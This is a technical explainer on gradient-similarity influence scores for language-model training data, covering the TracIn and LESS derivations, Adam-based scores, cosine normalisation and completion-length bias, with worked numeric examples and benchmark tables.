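# Gradient-similarity influence scores for LLM training data: definition, cost and known limits

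## What an influence score estimates

Training data attribution estimates which training examples are responsible for what a trained model does. Many attribution methods produce an influence score, which estimates how much one training example raises or lowers the model's error on a chosen output. Gradient-similarity methods, which are common for large language models, compute this score by comparing the direction in which training on the example would shift the model's parameters with the direction that would make the chosen output more likely. The example gets a high score if the two directions agree.

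An influence score helps identify which training texts would make a model better at a given skill. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) started with a pool of about 270,000 texts for teaching a language model to follow instructions. About 200,000 came from older language-processing datasets, and half of those texts included written-out reasoning. The other 70,000 were open-ended requests with answers written by people. One skill the model needed was answering questions about a given passage in any of nine languages. There were nine sample questions with answers for this skill, one per language, and nothing in the pool obviously came from the same task. Each text in the pool is a candidate example, and the nine questions with their answers form the target set.

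### Loss, gradient and training step

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The loss measures how badly the model predicts a known completion. For a single token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. It is about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, about 0.11 for 0.9, and zero only for a probability of 1. For a completion of many tokens, Xia and colleagues average the loss over the completion's tokens, excluding the prompt.

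An influence score uses lower loss on the target set as a proxy for better performance on the task. Xia and colleagues found that accuracy did not always rise when loss on their target examples fell, and they suspect the link is weakest where the model has to write long answers.

If one weight changes by a tiny amount, the loss changes by a tiny amount too, and the ratio of the two is the slope of the loss for that weight. The gradient is the list of these slopes for all the weights. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a training step moves the weights the opposite way:

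new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the step; in the LESS experiments it peaked at 0.00002. Training programs usually average the gradients of a batch of examples before each step. Xia and colleagues used batches of 128, so one epoch, or one pass through all 270,000 texts, takes about 2,100 steps. Most language models are trained with Adam, which also uses past gradients, but the plain rule is enough to show how the scores work. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training, often at the end of an epoch.

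The models, such as Llama-2-7B, had already learned from a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues that training on a smaller, more specific dataset. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources, leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added alongside them. For Llama-2-7B, these matrices held 135 million weights, 1.95 per cent of the size of the original model, so a gradient has 135 million entries instead of nearly seven billion.

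### Two arrows in a plane

If a model had only two weights, each gradient would be a pair of numbers that could be drawn as an arrow. The gradient of the target loss might be (4, 3) and the gradient of the loss on a candidate example (3, 4). The dot product multiplies the matching entries and adds the results to give 4 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 24. The cosine divides the dot product by the lengths of both arrows, here 5 and 5, which gives 0.96. The cosine depends only on the angle between the arrows. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

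Now take one training step on the candidate, with a learning rate of 0.01. The weights move by −0.03 and −0.04. The slopes of the target loss are 4 and 3, so the target loss changes by about 4 × (−0.03) + 3 × (−0.04) = −0.24, which is the dot product times the learning rate, with a minus sign. The model has not trained on the target at all, yet its loss there has gone down, because the change that suits the candidate also suits the target. The same sum works for other candidates:

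| Candidate gradient | Dot product with (4, 3) | Cosine | Approximate change in target loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 24 | 0.96 | −0.24 |
| (6, 8) | 48 | 0.96 | −0.48 |
| (−3, 4) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−3, −4) | −24 | −0.96 | +0.24 |

The change is approximate because the slopes shift as the weights move, but the error is small if the step is short. The first two rows show that the cosine ignores the length of the candidate's gradient: doubling that length doubles the effect of a plain training step but doesn't change the cosine. LESS still scores with cosines, for reasons related to completion length. The calculation also doesn't compare what the texts are about, so two texts on the same subject can have gradients at right angles, and two unrelated texts can have gradients that line up.

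*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) calls examples with a positive score proponents and those with a negative score opponents. A real pool does not always contain both. Xia and colleagues found no negative scores when they scored their candidates against MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Some candidates did score negative against the two other targets, but when Xia and colleagues read these examples, they saw no pattern that explained why.

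### Three quantities under one name

"Influence" has more than one definition in this literature. In their survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) describe some of the definitions as orthogonal to one another. Three definitions are relevant here.

The step effect of an example is the change in the target loss caused by the training steps that used it. Pruthi and colleagues define an ideal version, which tracks the target loss throughout training and adds up its change at every step taken on the example. If each step uses a single example, the step effects of all the examples sum exactly to the total change in the target loss over training. Tracking the loss requires choosing the target before training, so the practical score, called TracIn, uses saved checkpoints instead. It adds up the dot products of the example's and target's gradients at those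 checkpoints, each weighted by the learning rate. TracIn therefore estimates what a step on the example would have done at each checkpoint, whether or not the example was used in the run. LESS depends on this reading, since it scores the whole pool with checkpoints from a short run on a random 5 per cent of it.

The leave-one-out effect is the change in the target loss when the model is retrained without the example. It is the easiest of the three to explain to a non-specialist, but measuring it for every example in a pool of 270,000 would take 270,000 extra training runs. Two runs on identical data also differ by chance, and that difference can hide the effect of removing a single example.

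The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides a joint gain among the players. Applied to data, it measures the share of the total improvement that a training example deserves, calculated as the average improvement from adding that example over all orders in which the examples could be added. The usual version requires retraining on many subsets of the data. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) defines a version for a single run, in which the shares add up to the run's total reduction in loss.

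An invented example shows how far the three can differ. A dataset holds two identical copies of the only text that states some fact, and the target is a question about that fact. The step on the first copy lowers the target loss from 5 to 1, and the step on the second lowers it from 1 to 0.5, so the step effects are 4 and 0.5. These would swap if the copies came in the other order. Deleting either copy and retraining leaves the loss at 1 instead of 0.5, so each copy has a leave-one-out effect of 0.5. Averaged over both orders, each copy has a Shapley value of 2.25. Identical texts have identical gradients at any given checkpoint, so both copies get the same gradient score, and someone who adds the two scores will expect the second copy to help as much as the first.

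### From the step to the retrained model

The removal question is the oldest. In the 1970s, statisticians studying how far a single outlier could shift a fitted regression line developed influence functions, which estimate the leave-one-out effect without refitting. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, made the technique practical for neural networks. Their formula multiplies the two gradients as above but places a correction between them, the inverse of the Hessian (the matrix describing the curvature of the loss in every direction). Pruthi and colleagues (2020) dropped the correction and estimated the effect of the training steps actually taken instead of the effect of removing an example. LESS (2024) adapted their score to Adam and to completions of varying length, and used it to choose fine-tuning data. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026),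 in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, describe the approach as widely used for analysing and selecting the training data of language models.

Gradient similarity estimates the step effect, but much of the literature treats it as an estimate of the leave-one-out effect. *Concept Influence* (2026) describes gradient-based approaches as estimating the effect of retraining, and lists LESS as an amendment to influence functions. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says attribution aims to predict that a model trained without the identified examples would no longer show the behaviour, and applies this aim to methods that include plain dot products and cosines of gradients. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) calls the effect of removing a sample the "gold-standard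 definition" of influence. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) grades scores computed along the training path by their rank correlation with the results of retraining.

Xia and colleagues write that their score "does not permit counterfactual reasoning" about the whole of training, only about one step at a time. Hammoudeh and Lowd likewise leave TracIn out of their list of methods that estimate the leave-one-out effect.

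The two quantities differ because of the other training examples. A step effect is measured with the rest of training as it happened. If one deletes an example and retrains, every later step starts from slightly different weights, and the remaining data may teach the model the same thing or move the weights elsewhere. The Hessian correction is meant to account for this response, which Koh and Liang describe as the "resistance" of the other training points to the removal. They compared scores with and without the correction on a small model that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s. For a test image of a 7, the uncorrected product of gradients scored every training 7 as helpful and every 1 as harmful. With the correction, many of the 7s were scored as harmful, because they looked so unlike the test image that they made the model less sure of it. In another experiment, on all ten digits, the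 corrected formula closely matched the results of actual retraining. These simple models satisfy the formula's assumptions, but language models do not. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of actually reweighting or filtering the data.

Whether to use the leave-one-out effect or the step effect depends on the purpose. Pruthi and colleagues argue for the step effect when the data contain duplicates, because deleting one copy is likely to change nothing, even if the copies together matter a good deal.

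One use of influence scores is to explain an output. Pruthi and colleagues trained a classifier on encyclopedia entries and looked for the strongest opponents of its correct answer on Manuel Azaña, a Spanish head of government. They found entries on a poet, a pop singer and a musician, all labelled as artists but with some connection to politics. The step effect is informative on its own here, because the question is which texts pushed the model towards or away from its answer during training.

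Data selection also starts from the step effect, because someone choosing texts from a pool wants to know what training on them will do. The score estimates something close to this, but LESS scores each text separately and then trains on about 13,500 of them together.

The score is least suited to removing harmful data. He, Xia and Henderson (2024) used gradient matching to search harmless-looking fine-tuning data for examples that weaken a model's safety training. An engineer who deletes such examples and retrains needs to know how the new model will behave, which is the leave-one-out question applied to a group of examples.

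## Deriving the score from one training step

In the two-weight example, the learning rate times the dot product of the gradients approximated the drop in the target loss. The same holds for a model with billions of weights, and Pruthi and colleagues build their score on this approximation.

Let θₜ be the weights before training step t, ηₜ the learning rate at that step, ℓ the loss and ∇ℓ its gradient. If the weights change only a little, a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces the curved loss with a straight line through its current value, gives

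ℓ(target, θₜ₊₁) ≈ ℓ(target, θₜ) + ∇ℓ(target, θₜ) · (θₜ₊₁ − θₜ)

Suppose the step is a plain gradient step on one candidate. This is the simplest case of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and it changes the weights by

θₜ₊₁ − θₜ = −ηₜ ∇ℓ(candidate, θₜ)

Putting the second line into the first and rearranging gives the reduction in the target loss:

ℓ(target, θₜ) − ℓ(target, θₜ₊₁) ≈ ηₜ ∇ℓ(target, θₜ) · ∇ℓ(candidate, θₜ)

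The right-hand side is the dot-product score for a single step. It is positive if the step should lower the target loss. The error is of order η², so halving the learning rate halves the predicted reduction but cuts the error to about a quarter.

We can calculate the error directly for a model with one weight, θ. Let the target loss be ½(θ − 2)² and the candidate loss ½(θ − 3)², and start at θ = 0. The slopes there are −2 and −3, with a product of 6, so at a learning rate of 0.1 the predicted reduction in target loss is 0.6. A training step on the candidate moves θ to 0.3, which lowers the target loss from 2 to ½ × 1.7² = 1.445. The true reduction is therefore 0.555, which is 0.045 less than predicted.

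| Learning rate | θ after the step | Predicted reduction | True reduction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.555 | 0.045 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.875 | 1.125 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 9.0 | −1.125 | 10.125 |

Raising the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies the error by 25. At 0.5, the predicted decrease of 3.0 is impossible because the target loss started at only 2. At 1.5, the step overshoots and the target loss rises, even though the score is positive. All the predictions are too high because this target loss curves upwards, away from the straight line used to predict it.

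The score also depends on the current weights. When θ is between 2 and 3, the slope of the target loss is positive, while the slope of the candidate loss is still negative. A small step on the candidate now raises the target loss, so the same example is a proponent early in training and an opponent later.

In 2020 Pruthi and colleagues tested the straight-line approximation on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with a network of 240,000 weights. For 100 test images, they compared the predicted and actual changes in loss at every training step and found a correlation of 0.978. This was good evidence for a small network trained with small steps, but Llama-2-7B is nearly 30,000 times larger. The test also compared whole batches, so it did not check whether the formula divides credit correctly among the examples in a batch. And correlation ignores scale, so it would have been the same if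 every prediction had been twice too large. For scores that follow an example's effect to the end of training, *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* reports that the first-order error grows with the learning rate and the number of remaining steps.

### Batches and whole runs

When a step averages the gradients of b examples, the change in the weights is a sum of b terms, and so is the predicted reduction in the target loss. Each example's share is

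(ηₜ / b) ∇ℓ(target, θₜ) · ∇ℓ(candidate, θₜ)

Only the approximation divides up like this. Pruthi and colleagues see no obvious way to split the actual change in loss among the examples in a batch. Hammoudeh and Lowd object to splitting it equally, because examples that made the prediction worse would get the same credit as those that improved it.

Adding a second candidate to the batch, with a loss of ½(θ + 1)², shows the difference. Its slope at θ = 0 is +1, so the average slope of the batch is −1. At a learning rate of 0.1, θ moves to 0.1 and the target loss falls by 0.195. An equal split would give each example 0.0975. The first-order shares are 0.3 for the original candidate and −0.1 for the new one, which pushed θ in the direction that raises the target loss. These shares add up to 0.2, slightly more than the true reduction.

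The missing part includes the interaction between the examples. As Xia and colleagues point out, the first-order approximation can be accurate only if this interaction is negligible. TracIn and LESS leave it out, but some newer methods keep part of it. *OPUS* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), which chooses training data at every step, adds the next term of the Taylor expansion. This term involves the candidate's update, the updates of the examples already chosen for the batch, and the Hessian of the target loss. The Hessian of a language model is too large to compute, so *OPUS* replaces it with the identity matrix. The term then lowers the score of any candidate that would push the weights the same way as the rest of the batch.

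To score an example over a whole run, one adds up its shares at every step whose batch contained it:

TracIn = Σ (ηₜ / b) ∇ℓ(target, θₜ) · ∇ℓ(candidate, θₜ)

When each training step uses one example, the ideal influences, which use the actual changes in loss, add up exactly to the total reduction in the target loss. The loss after each step is also the loss before the next, so everything in the sum cancels except the first and last losses.

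Over several steps, the first-order scores no longer add up to the total reduction in loss. For example, when the model trains on the same two candidates one after the other at a learning rate of 0.1, the first step lowers the target loss from 2 to 1.445, and the second moves θ back to 0.17 and raises the loss to about 1.674. The ideal influences are 0.555 and −0.229, and their sum, 0.326, is the total reduction. The first-order scores are 0.6 and −0.221, which add up to 0.379. In this example, the approximation overestimates the first candidate's benefit and underestimates the second's harm, so the errors accumulate instead of cancelling.

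A derivation that starts from the leave-one-out effect can give nearly the same sum. HyDRA (Chen et al., 2021) tracks how a small change in one example's importance alters the weights through all later steps. Its fast version sets the Hessians at those steps to zero. Hammoudeh and Lowd show that for plain SGD without weight decay, this version differs from TracIn only in using the target's gradient at the end of training instead of at each step. Setting the Hessians to zero assumes that later steps do not respond to the change. To the extent that this assumption holds, the dot-product score also gives some information about the effect of removing an example.

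### Checkpoints in place of steps

TracIn needs the weights at every step that used the example, so in effect one has to replay the training run. The practical version, TracInCP, uses only the saved checkpoints θ₁, θ₂, … θₖ:

TracInCP = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇ℓ(target, θᵢ) · ∇ℓ(candidate, θᵢ)

To compute the score from checkpoints instead of individual steps, Pruthi and colleagues assume that training uses each example exactly once between consecutive checkpoints, with a constant learning rate over that interval. They then evaluate both gradients at the first checkpoint after the example is used. The formula also drops the factor 1/b, which doesn't change the ranking because the factor is the same for every candidate. Reading the score as a change in loss requires restoring that factor, and even then the scores add up only roughly to the total reduction in loss.

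Pruthi and colleagues see the substitution as an advantage because the score no longer depends on the order in which a particular run visited the examples. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, that order can make the ideal scores of two identical examples differ by several orders of magnitude, so the single score TracInCP gives both is closer to the average expected over many runs.

The disadvantage is that the gradients come from a few points in training instead of from the moments when the example was used. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that this may reduce the accuracy of the estimate. In experiments on MNIST, Pruthi and colleagues found that TracInCP agreed better with the step-by-step version when it used a single checkpoint from the middle of training than when it used the last one. Adding checkpoints improved the agreement, especially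 if they came from periods when the loss was falling quickly. Late in training the gradients are tiny and add little, and using the final model alone can give noisy scores. Pruthi and colleagues also advise against checkpoints from the very beginning, when the loss fluctuates.

Scores from different checkpoints can also rank different examples highly. Pruthi and colleagues changed the labels of a tenth of the images in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, and used the scores to find the mislabelled images. Scores from the epoch 30 checkpoint placed more of the mislabelled deer and frogs near the top, while those from epoch 150 placed more of the mislabelled trucks there. They attribute this to the model learning different classes at different times.

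### What the learning rate does

The learning rate converts the dot product into a change in loss, so a strong alignment had little effect on the target when the model was taking tiny steps. A sum over several checkpoints therefore gives more weight to those from periods of large steps. If the learning rate is constant, leaving it out does not change the ranking.

The learning rate usually changes during fine-tuning. In the LESS experiments, it rose to a peak and then decayed. If each example were scored with the learning rate of the step that used it, an example drawn early in an epoch could score higher than an equally useful one drawn later, just because of the shuffling. Xia and colleagues avoid this by using the average learning rate of each epoch.

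Weighting checkpoints by learning rate may matter less than the derivation suggests. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the learning rate fell in stages from 0.1 to 0.0001, yet Pruthi and colleagues found mislabelled images about equally well when they weighted all checkpoints equally. They took this as support for omitting the learning rate to simplify the code. A likely reason for the result is that gradients shrink late in training, so late checkpoints add little to a dot product even at full weight. This reason does not apply to the cosine score, which scales every gradient to length one and so leaves the learning rate as the only weighting between checkpoints. The experiment was also a special case, because it measured each image's influence on its own loss and used only the last layer of the network.

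### Replacing the SGD step with Adam

The second line of the derivation holds only for a plain SGD step. Adam and AdamW update the weights differently. Pruthi and colleagues noted that a different optimizer would change this line, but they expected the practical checkpoint formula to keep its form. Hammoudeh and Lowd count the SGD assumption among TracIn's weaknesses.

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight. If g is the gradient at step t, then

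mₜ = β₁ mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁) g

vₜ = β₂ vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂) g²

The first moment m, also called momentum, is an average of recent gradients, and the second moment v is an average of their squares. Both start at zero and would be too small in the first steps, so Adam rescales them:

m̂ₜ = mₜ / (1 − β₁ᵗ)

v̂ₜ = vₜ / (1 − β₂ᵗ)

The Adam update then replaces the gradient in the training step:

θₜ₊₁ − θₜ = −ηₜ Γ, where Γ = m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

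All operations apply to each weight separately, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. AdamW adds weight decay, which is the same for every candidate.

The Taylor expansion holds for any small step, so the new score only needs Γ in place of the candidate's gradient:

reduction in target loss ≈ ηₜ ∇ℓ(target, θₜ) · Γ(candidate, θₜ)

The score uses the target's ordinary gradient because the model takes no step on the target and the gradient only measures the slope of the target's loss.

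Adam's division by √v̂ can turn a helpful example into a harmful one. Suppose the target gradient is (1, 1) and the candidate gradient is (3, −1). Their dot product is 2, so an SGD step on the candidate would lower the target loss. If past gradients were large for the first weight and small for the second, √v̂ might be (10, 1). Leaving momentum aside, Adam would then turn the candidate's gradient into (0.3, −1). Its dot product with the target gradient would be −0.7, so the step would raise the target loss.

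The other change is momentum. The usual value of β₁ is 0.9, which makes the numerator, before rescaling,

0.9 mₜ₋₁ + 0.1 g

Momentum from earlier steps, which is the same for every candidate, gets nine-tenths of the weight in this average, and the gradient of the text being scored gets the remaining tenth. The candidate's part can still be larger than a tenth of the total, because the gradients of many batches partly cancel in the average, while the gradient of a single text can be long. Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi (2026) similarly warn in *OptiSelect* that the same default of 0.9 in Lion, another optimizer, does not by itself show that momentum dominates.

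Wang and colleagues and Fan and colleagues both treat √v̂ as the same for all candidates. This is a further approximation, since a candidate's own squared gradient enters v. With this approximation, the update splits into a part that depends on the candidate and a shared momentum part. The momentum part adds the same number to every dot-product score, so they drop it and score each candidate using its gradient divided by (√v̂ + ε). Dividing an Adam step on a batch into one share per example requires the same approximation.

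LESS uses the cosine instead, so the shared momentum can still affect the ranking. In an invented example, √v̂ is 1 for both weights, the target gradient is (1, 0) and the past momentum is (0, 1). Text A has the gradient (1, 0) and text B has (3, 4). Their cosines with the target are 1 and 0.6, so A ranks first. With momentum included, Γ is (0.1, 0.9) for A and (0.3, 1.3) for B, and the cosines are 0.11 and 0.22. B now ranks first because its gradient is longer relative to the momentum. The cosine is supposed to remove the effect of gradient length, but with shared momentum some of that effect remains.

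Momentum also spreads an example's effect over many steps. Its gradient has a weight of 0.1 in the numerator at the first step, 0.09 at the next and 0.081 at the one after. These weights add up to about 65 per cent of the gradient's total effect on the numerator after ten steps, but the one-step score counts only the first 10 per cent. Hammoudeh and Lowd observe that TracIn's derivation assumes each step affects later ones only through the model's weights, and that the method would lose much of its simplicity if it included momentum. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* tracks an example's effect through both moments to the end of the run, and finds that assuming SGD causes substantial error in models trained with AdamW.

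### Why scoring starts with a warm-up run

Someone explaining a finished model can use its training checkpoints, if they still exist. Using the score to choose training data is circular, because the score requires checkpoints from a run on the data it is meant to choose. Adam adds to the problem because its m and v depend on the gradients of all earlier batches.

Xia and colleagues avoid this problem with a warm-up run, in which they train the model for four epochs on a small random sample of the pool and save a checkpoint after each epoch. These checkpoints and Adam's moment estimates from the same run are enough to score every text in the pool.

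The warm-up run only approximates the real one. Its checkpoints provide gradients for a model that is learning from a random mix of texts, and training on the selected texts will lead to different weights. Wang et al. and Fan et al. avoid this mismatch by selecting data during the real run. At every step they draw more candidates than they need, score them with the current weights and optimizer state, and train on the higher-scoring ones. But they have to choose the target before training starts and need a new run for each new target, whereas one warm-up run can serve any number of targets.

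Xia and colleagues found that skipping the warm-up and taking the gradients from the original Llama-2-7B removed almost all the benefit of selection. They trained on the top-scoring 5 per cent of the pool and averaged the results over three benchmarks. The average was 46.2, compared with 49.3 with the usual warm-up run and 46.0 for a random selection. Scoring with the chat version of Llama-2-7B, which had already been through instruction tuning on other data, also gave 46.2. Xia and colleagues suspect that the gradients are useful only once the model has adapted to the kind of data in the pool.

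Two things besides warm-up differed in this comparison. Xia and colleagues had no Adam state for the original models, so they used the SGD score, and each original model provided one set of weights instead of four. The missing Adam state is unlikely to explain most of the gap, because SGD scores worked well after a warm-up run.

### SGD, SignGD and Adam scores compared

That result comes from a separate experiment, in which Xia and colleagues tested whether the Adam update improves the selection. They ran the warm-up on the whole pool this time, scored the texts with three update rules, and trained Llama-2-7B on the top 5 per cent of each ranking.

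One of the rules, SignGD, keeps only the sign of each entry of the gradient. Adam does the same on its first step, because the rescaled averages are then m̂ = g and v̂ = g², so each entry of the update is the entry of g divided by its absolute value, which is +1 or −1. Earlier theoretical work suggested that fine-tuning is short enough to stay close to this first-step behavior. A SignGD score also needs no optimizer state.

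| Benchmark | Random | SGD | SignGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 46.5 | 50.9 | 49.7 | 51.6 |
| TydiQA (questions on a passage, several languages) | 52.7 | 58.1 | 54.8 | 57.9 |
| BBH (hard reasoning tasks) | 38.9 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 41.9 |
| Average | 46.0 | 49.7 | 47.8 | 50.5 |

Most of the improvement comes from using gradients at all. The SGD score gains 3.7 points over random selection, and the Adam score adds another 0.8. Adam leads SGD by 1.9 points on BBH and 0.7 on MMLU but trails by 0.2 on TydiQA. Xia and colleagues don't report the variation between runs for this comparison. In their main experiments with the same model, LESS had a standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.7 points on each benchmark, so only the lead on BBH is clearly larger than the usual variation. SignGD did worse than SGD on all three benchmarks, which suggests that the relative sizes of the gradient's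 entries carry useful information.

The Adam form may also help for reasons that have little to do with matching the optimizer. Fan and colleagues pre-trained models of 124 million and 720 million weights, selecting data at every step, and tried scoring rules that did not match the optimizer in use. Adam's rescaling gave the best selection even for models trained with Muon, whose update rule is quite different. If matching the actual step were all that mattered, the Muon-based score should have done best. In their theory, the benefit of selection comes from the spread of the candidates' scores, so picking the highest gains more when the scores are further apart.

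## Choosing the normalisation, the target outputs and the tokens

LESS scores a candidate by the cosine between its Adam update and the target's gradient. Xia and colleagues define the influence of a candidate example z on a target example z′ as

Influence(z, z′) = Σᵢ η̄ᵢ cos(∇ℓ(z′, θᵢ), Γ(z, θᵢ))

The sum covers the four epochs of the warm-up run. θᵢ denotes the weights at the end of epoch i, and η̄ᵢ is the average learning rate during that epoch. ∇ℓ(z′, θᵢ) is the gradient of the target's loss at those weights, and Γ(z, θᵢ) is the Adam update that a training step on the candidate would produce there. Without the cosine's division by the lengths of the two vectors, the formula would be TracIn's checkpoint sum with the Adam update in place of the candidate's gradient.

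### Dot products and completion length

Dividing by the gradient's length corrects a side effect of averaging. LESS averages the loss over the tokens of a completion, so the completion's gradient is the average of its token gradients, which is shorter when they point in different directions. If all token gradients had length 1 and were at right angles to one another, the average over T tokens would have length 1/√T, which is 0.5 for 4 tokens and 0.1 for 100. Xia and colleagues sketch a model with less shrinkage, in which each token gradient is the sum of a part common to the whole completion and independent noise. As the completion grows, the noise averages out and the common part remains. They doubt that the noise is independent, because the tokens of a text are related.

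Actual gradients also shrink as the text gets longer, though more slowly than 1/√T. *In Good GRACEs* (2025), a paper on choosing which model's outputs to train a smaller model on, reports that the norm of the averaged gradient falls roughly as 1/log T. Going from 10 tokens to 1,000 would then cut the norm to a third, compared with a tenth under 1/√T. The suggested reason is that longer texts contain a larger share of tokens that contribute little to the gradient. *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation* (2025) reports a negative correlation between gradient norm and number of answer tokens at every checkpoint of a Llama-2-7B fine-tuning run, with checkpoints taken every ten steps. Xia and colleagues found the same decay in the Adam update, so changing the optimizer in the formula does not remove it.

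A dot product grows in proportion to the length of the candidate's vector, so it ranks short completions too high. To see how much this matters, Xia and colleagues selected 5 per cent of the pool with each kind of score and trained Llama-2-7B on the result:

| Benchmark | Result: random | Result: dot product | Result: cosine | Tokens: dot product | Tokens: cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.5 | 47.3 | 50.2 | 11.3 | 15.1 |
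| TydiQA | 52.7 | 52.3 | 56.2 | 19.7 | 44.4 |
| BBH | 38.9 | 37.4 | 41.5 | 19.0 | 101.2 |

The token columns give the average length of the selected completions, which was 105.4 tokens for random selection. Selection by dot product averages 45.7 over the three benchmarks, slightly below random selection at 46.0, so the length bias cancelled the entire benefit of using gradients. The drop in score is clearest on BBH, where answers include written-out reasoning, because a model that trains only on very short completions gets no practice at writing long ones. With cosines, the completions selected for BBH are almost as long as randomly selected ones.

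For MMLU, the cosine still picked completions averaging only 15 tokens. This may be appropriate, because MMLU answers are single letters, and most of the selected texts came from a collection of converted language-processing datasets with short answers. The MMLU result rose by 2.9 points while the average length rose by fewer than four tokens, so much of the gain must come from choosing different short texts rather than longer ones.

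Some of the preference for short texts may remain after normalisation. *TRIM* (2025) compares selections for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The texts chosen by LESS averaged 323 tokens, and those chosen by TRIM, which scores individual tokens, averaged 446. These averages do not show which length is better for the task.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, found the opposite bias, in favour of long passages. They traced 5,415 facts back to the 365 million web passages on which they had trained an 8-billion-parameter model. They summed each passage's token gradients instead of averaging them, so long passages had gradients with larger norms, and dot products often retrieved long passages unrelated to the fact. Kim and colleagues also describe the cosine as a way to stop long answers from dominating,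 but they average the loss over the answer's tokens, and with that loss the measured bias favours short answers. The sum and the average of the same token gradients point in the same direction, so for plain gradients the cosine is the same either way.

Chang and colleagues took one further training step on each of the top ten passages retrieved for a fact and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. The average rise was 0.04 per cent for passages found with dot products and 1.95 per cent for those found with cosines. In theory, the dot product should have done better, because it estimates the effect of exactly such a step, whereas the cosine does not account for the size of the candidate's gradient. Chang and colleagues conclude that normalisation removes noise. Another possible reason is that the straight-line approximation is least accurate for large steps, which large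 gradients tend to produce.

### What the cosine gives up

Suppose the target gradient is (1, 0) at two checkpoints, with learning rates of 0.1 and 0.02. Candidate A has the gradient (3, 4) at the first checkpoint and (4, 3) at the second. Candidate B has (0.8, 0.6) and then (0.6, 0.8). A's gradients have length 5 and B's have length 1.

| Score | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Dot products × learning rate | 0.1 × 3 + 0.02 × 4 = 0.38 | 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.092 |
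| Cosines × learning rate | 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.076 | 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.092 |
| Cosines, equal weights | 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 | 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 |

A is four times as influential as B when scored by dot products. B ranks first when scored by cosines weighted by learning rate, but only because its better alignment came at the checkpoint with the higher learning rate. A and B tie on cosines if both checkpoints count equally.

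Only the dot-product scores are in units of loss. A plain gradient step on A at each checkpoint would lower the target loss by about 0.38 in total, but the figure of 0.076 can't be read this way. At a single checkpoint, the cosine ranks candidates by how much they would lower the target loss if each moved the weights by the same distance. In real training, that distance varies. A text that the model already predicts almost perfectly has a tiny gradient, so a plain step on it changes almost nothing, yet its cosine with the target can be as high as that of a text the model could still learn a lot from.

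The learning rate also becomes only a weight on each checkpoint rather than a step size, so a constant rate does not affect the ranking. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) uses a single checkpoint and omits the rate. With the decaying schedule of a LESS warm-up run, the four checkpoints carry roughly 42, 32, 19 and 6 per cent of the total weight, so the ranking depends mostly on the first half of the run. Equal weights are just as reasonable if there is no reason to trust early checkpoints more than late ones.

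The dot product, weighted by the run's actual learning rates, is the right form for measuring how much each example lowered the target loss during that run, because only its scores add up approximately to the change in loss. The evidence favours the cosine for ranking texts of very different lengths. He, Xia and Henderson (2024) also switched to normalised gradients in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, after raw gradients selected short texts that made no intuitive sense.

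### Combining several target examples

A target set normally holds more than one example, and the score depends on whether one averages the gradients before computing the cosine or averages the separate cosines. For example, if two target examples have gradients (10, 0) and (0, 1), their average gradient is (5, 0.5). Its cosine is 0.995 with a candidate whose gradient is (1, 0), and 0.1 with a candidate whose gradient is (0, 1). Averaging each candidate's cosines with the two targets instead gives both candidates a score of 0.5.

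Averaging the target gradients before comparing them with a candidate gives the gradient of the average target loss, which suits someone who wants that average to fall as fast as possible. The targets with the largest gradients then dominate. These are often the targets with the shortest answers, because gradients shrink with completion length, so the length bias that the cosine removed from the candidates can return through the target set. Averaging the cosines instead counts every target equally. It needs no more comparisons, because one can scale each target gradient to unit norm, average the results, and take a single dot product with the normalised candidate gradient.

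LESS averages gradients before normalising them, but only within a subtask. For TydiQA, each language is a subtask with one example, so the order makes no difference. It can matter for MMLU, which has five examples for each of its 57 subjects, and for BBH, which has three for each of 23 tasks. *ClusterUCB* (2025), a variant of gradient-based selection that needs less compute, averages the normalised scores within each subtask instead.

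Both methods then take a candidate's highest score over all subtasks. Suppose one text scores 0.3 for Bengali and 0 for the other eight languages, while another scores 0.1 for all nine. The first text ranks higher by maximum (0.3 against 0.1), but the second ranks higher by mean (0.1 against 0.033). Xia and colleagues chose the maximum so that a text could be selected for helping with any one subtask. The maximum suits a target made up of separate skills that each need their own training examples. The mean suits a single behaviour that all the target examples show in different ways.

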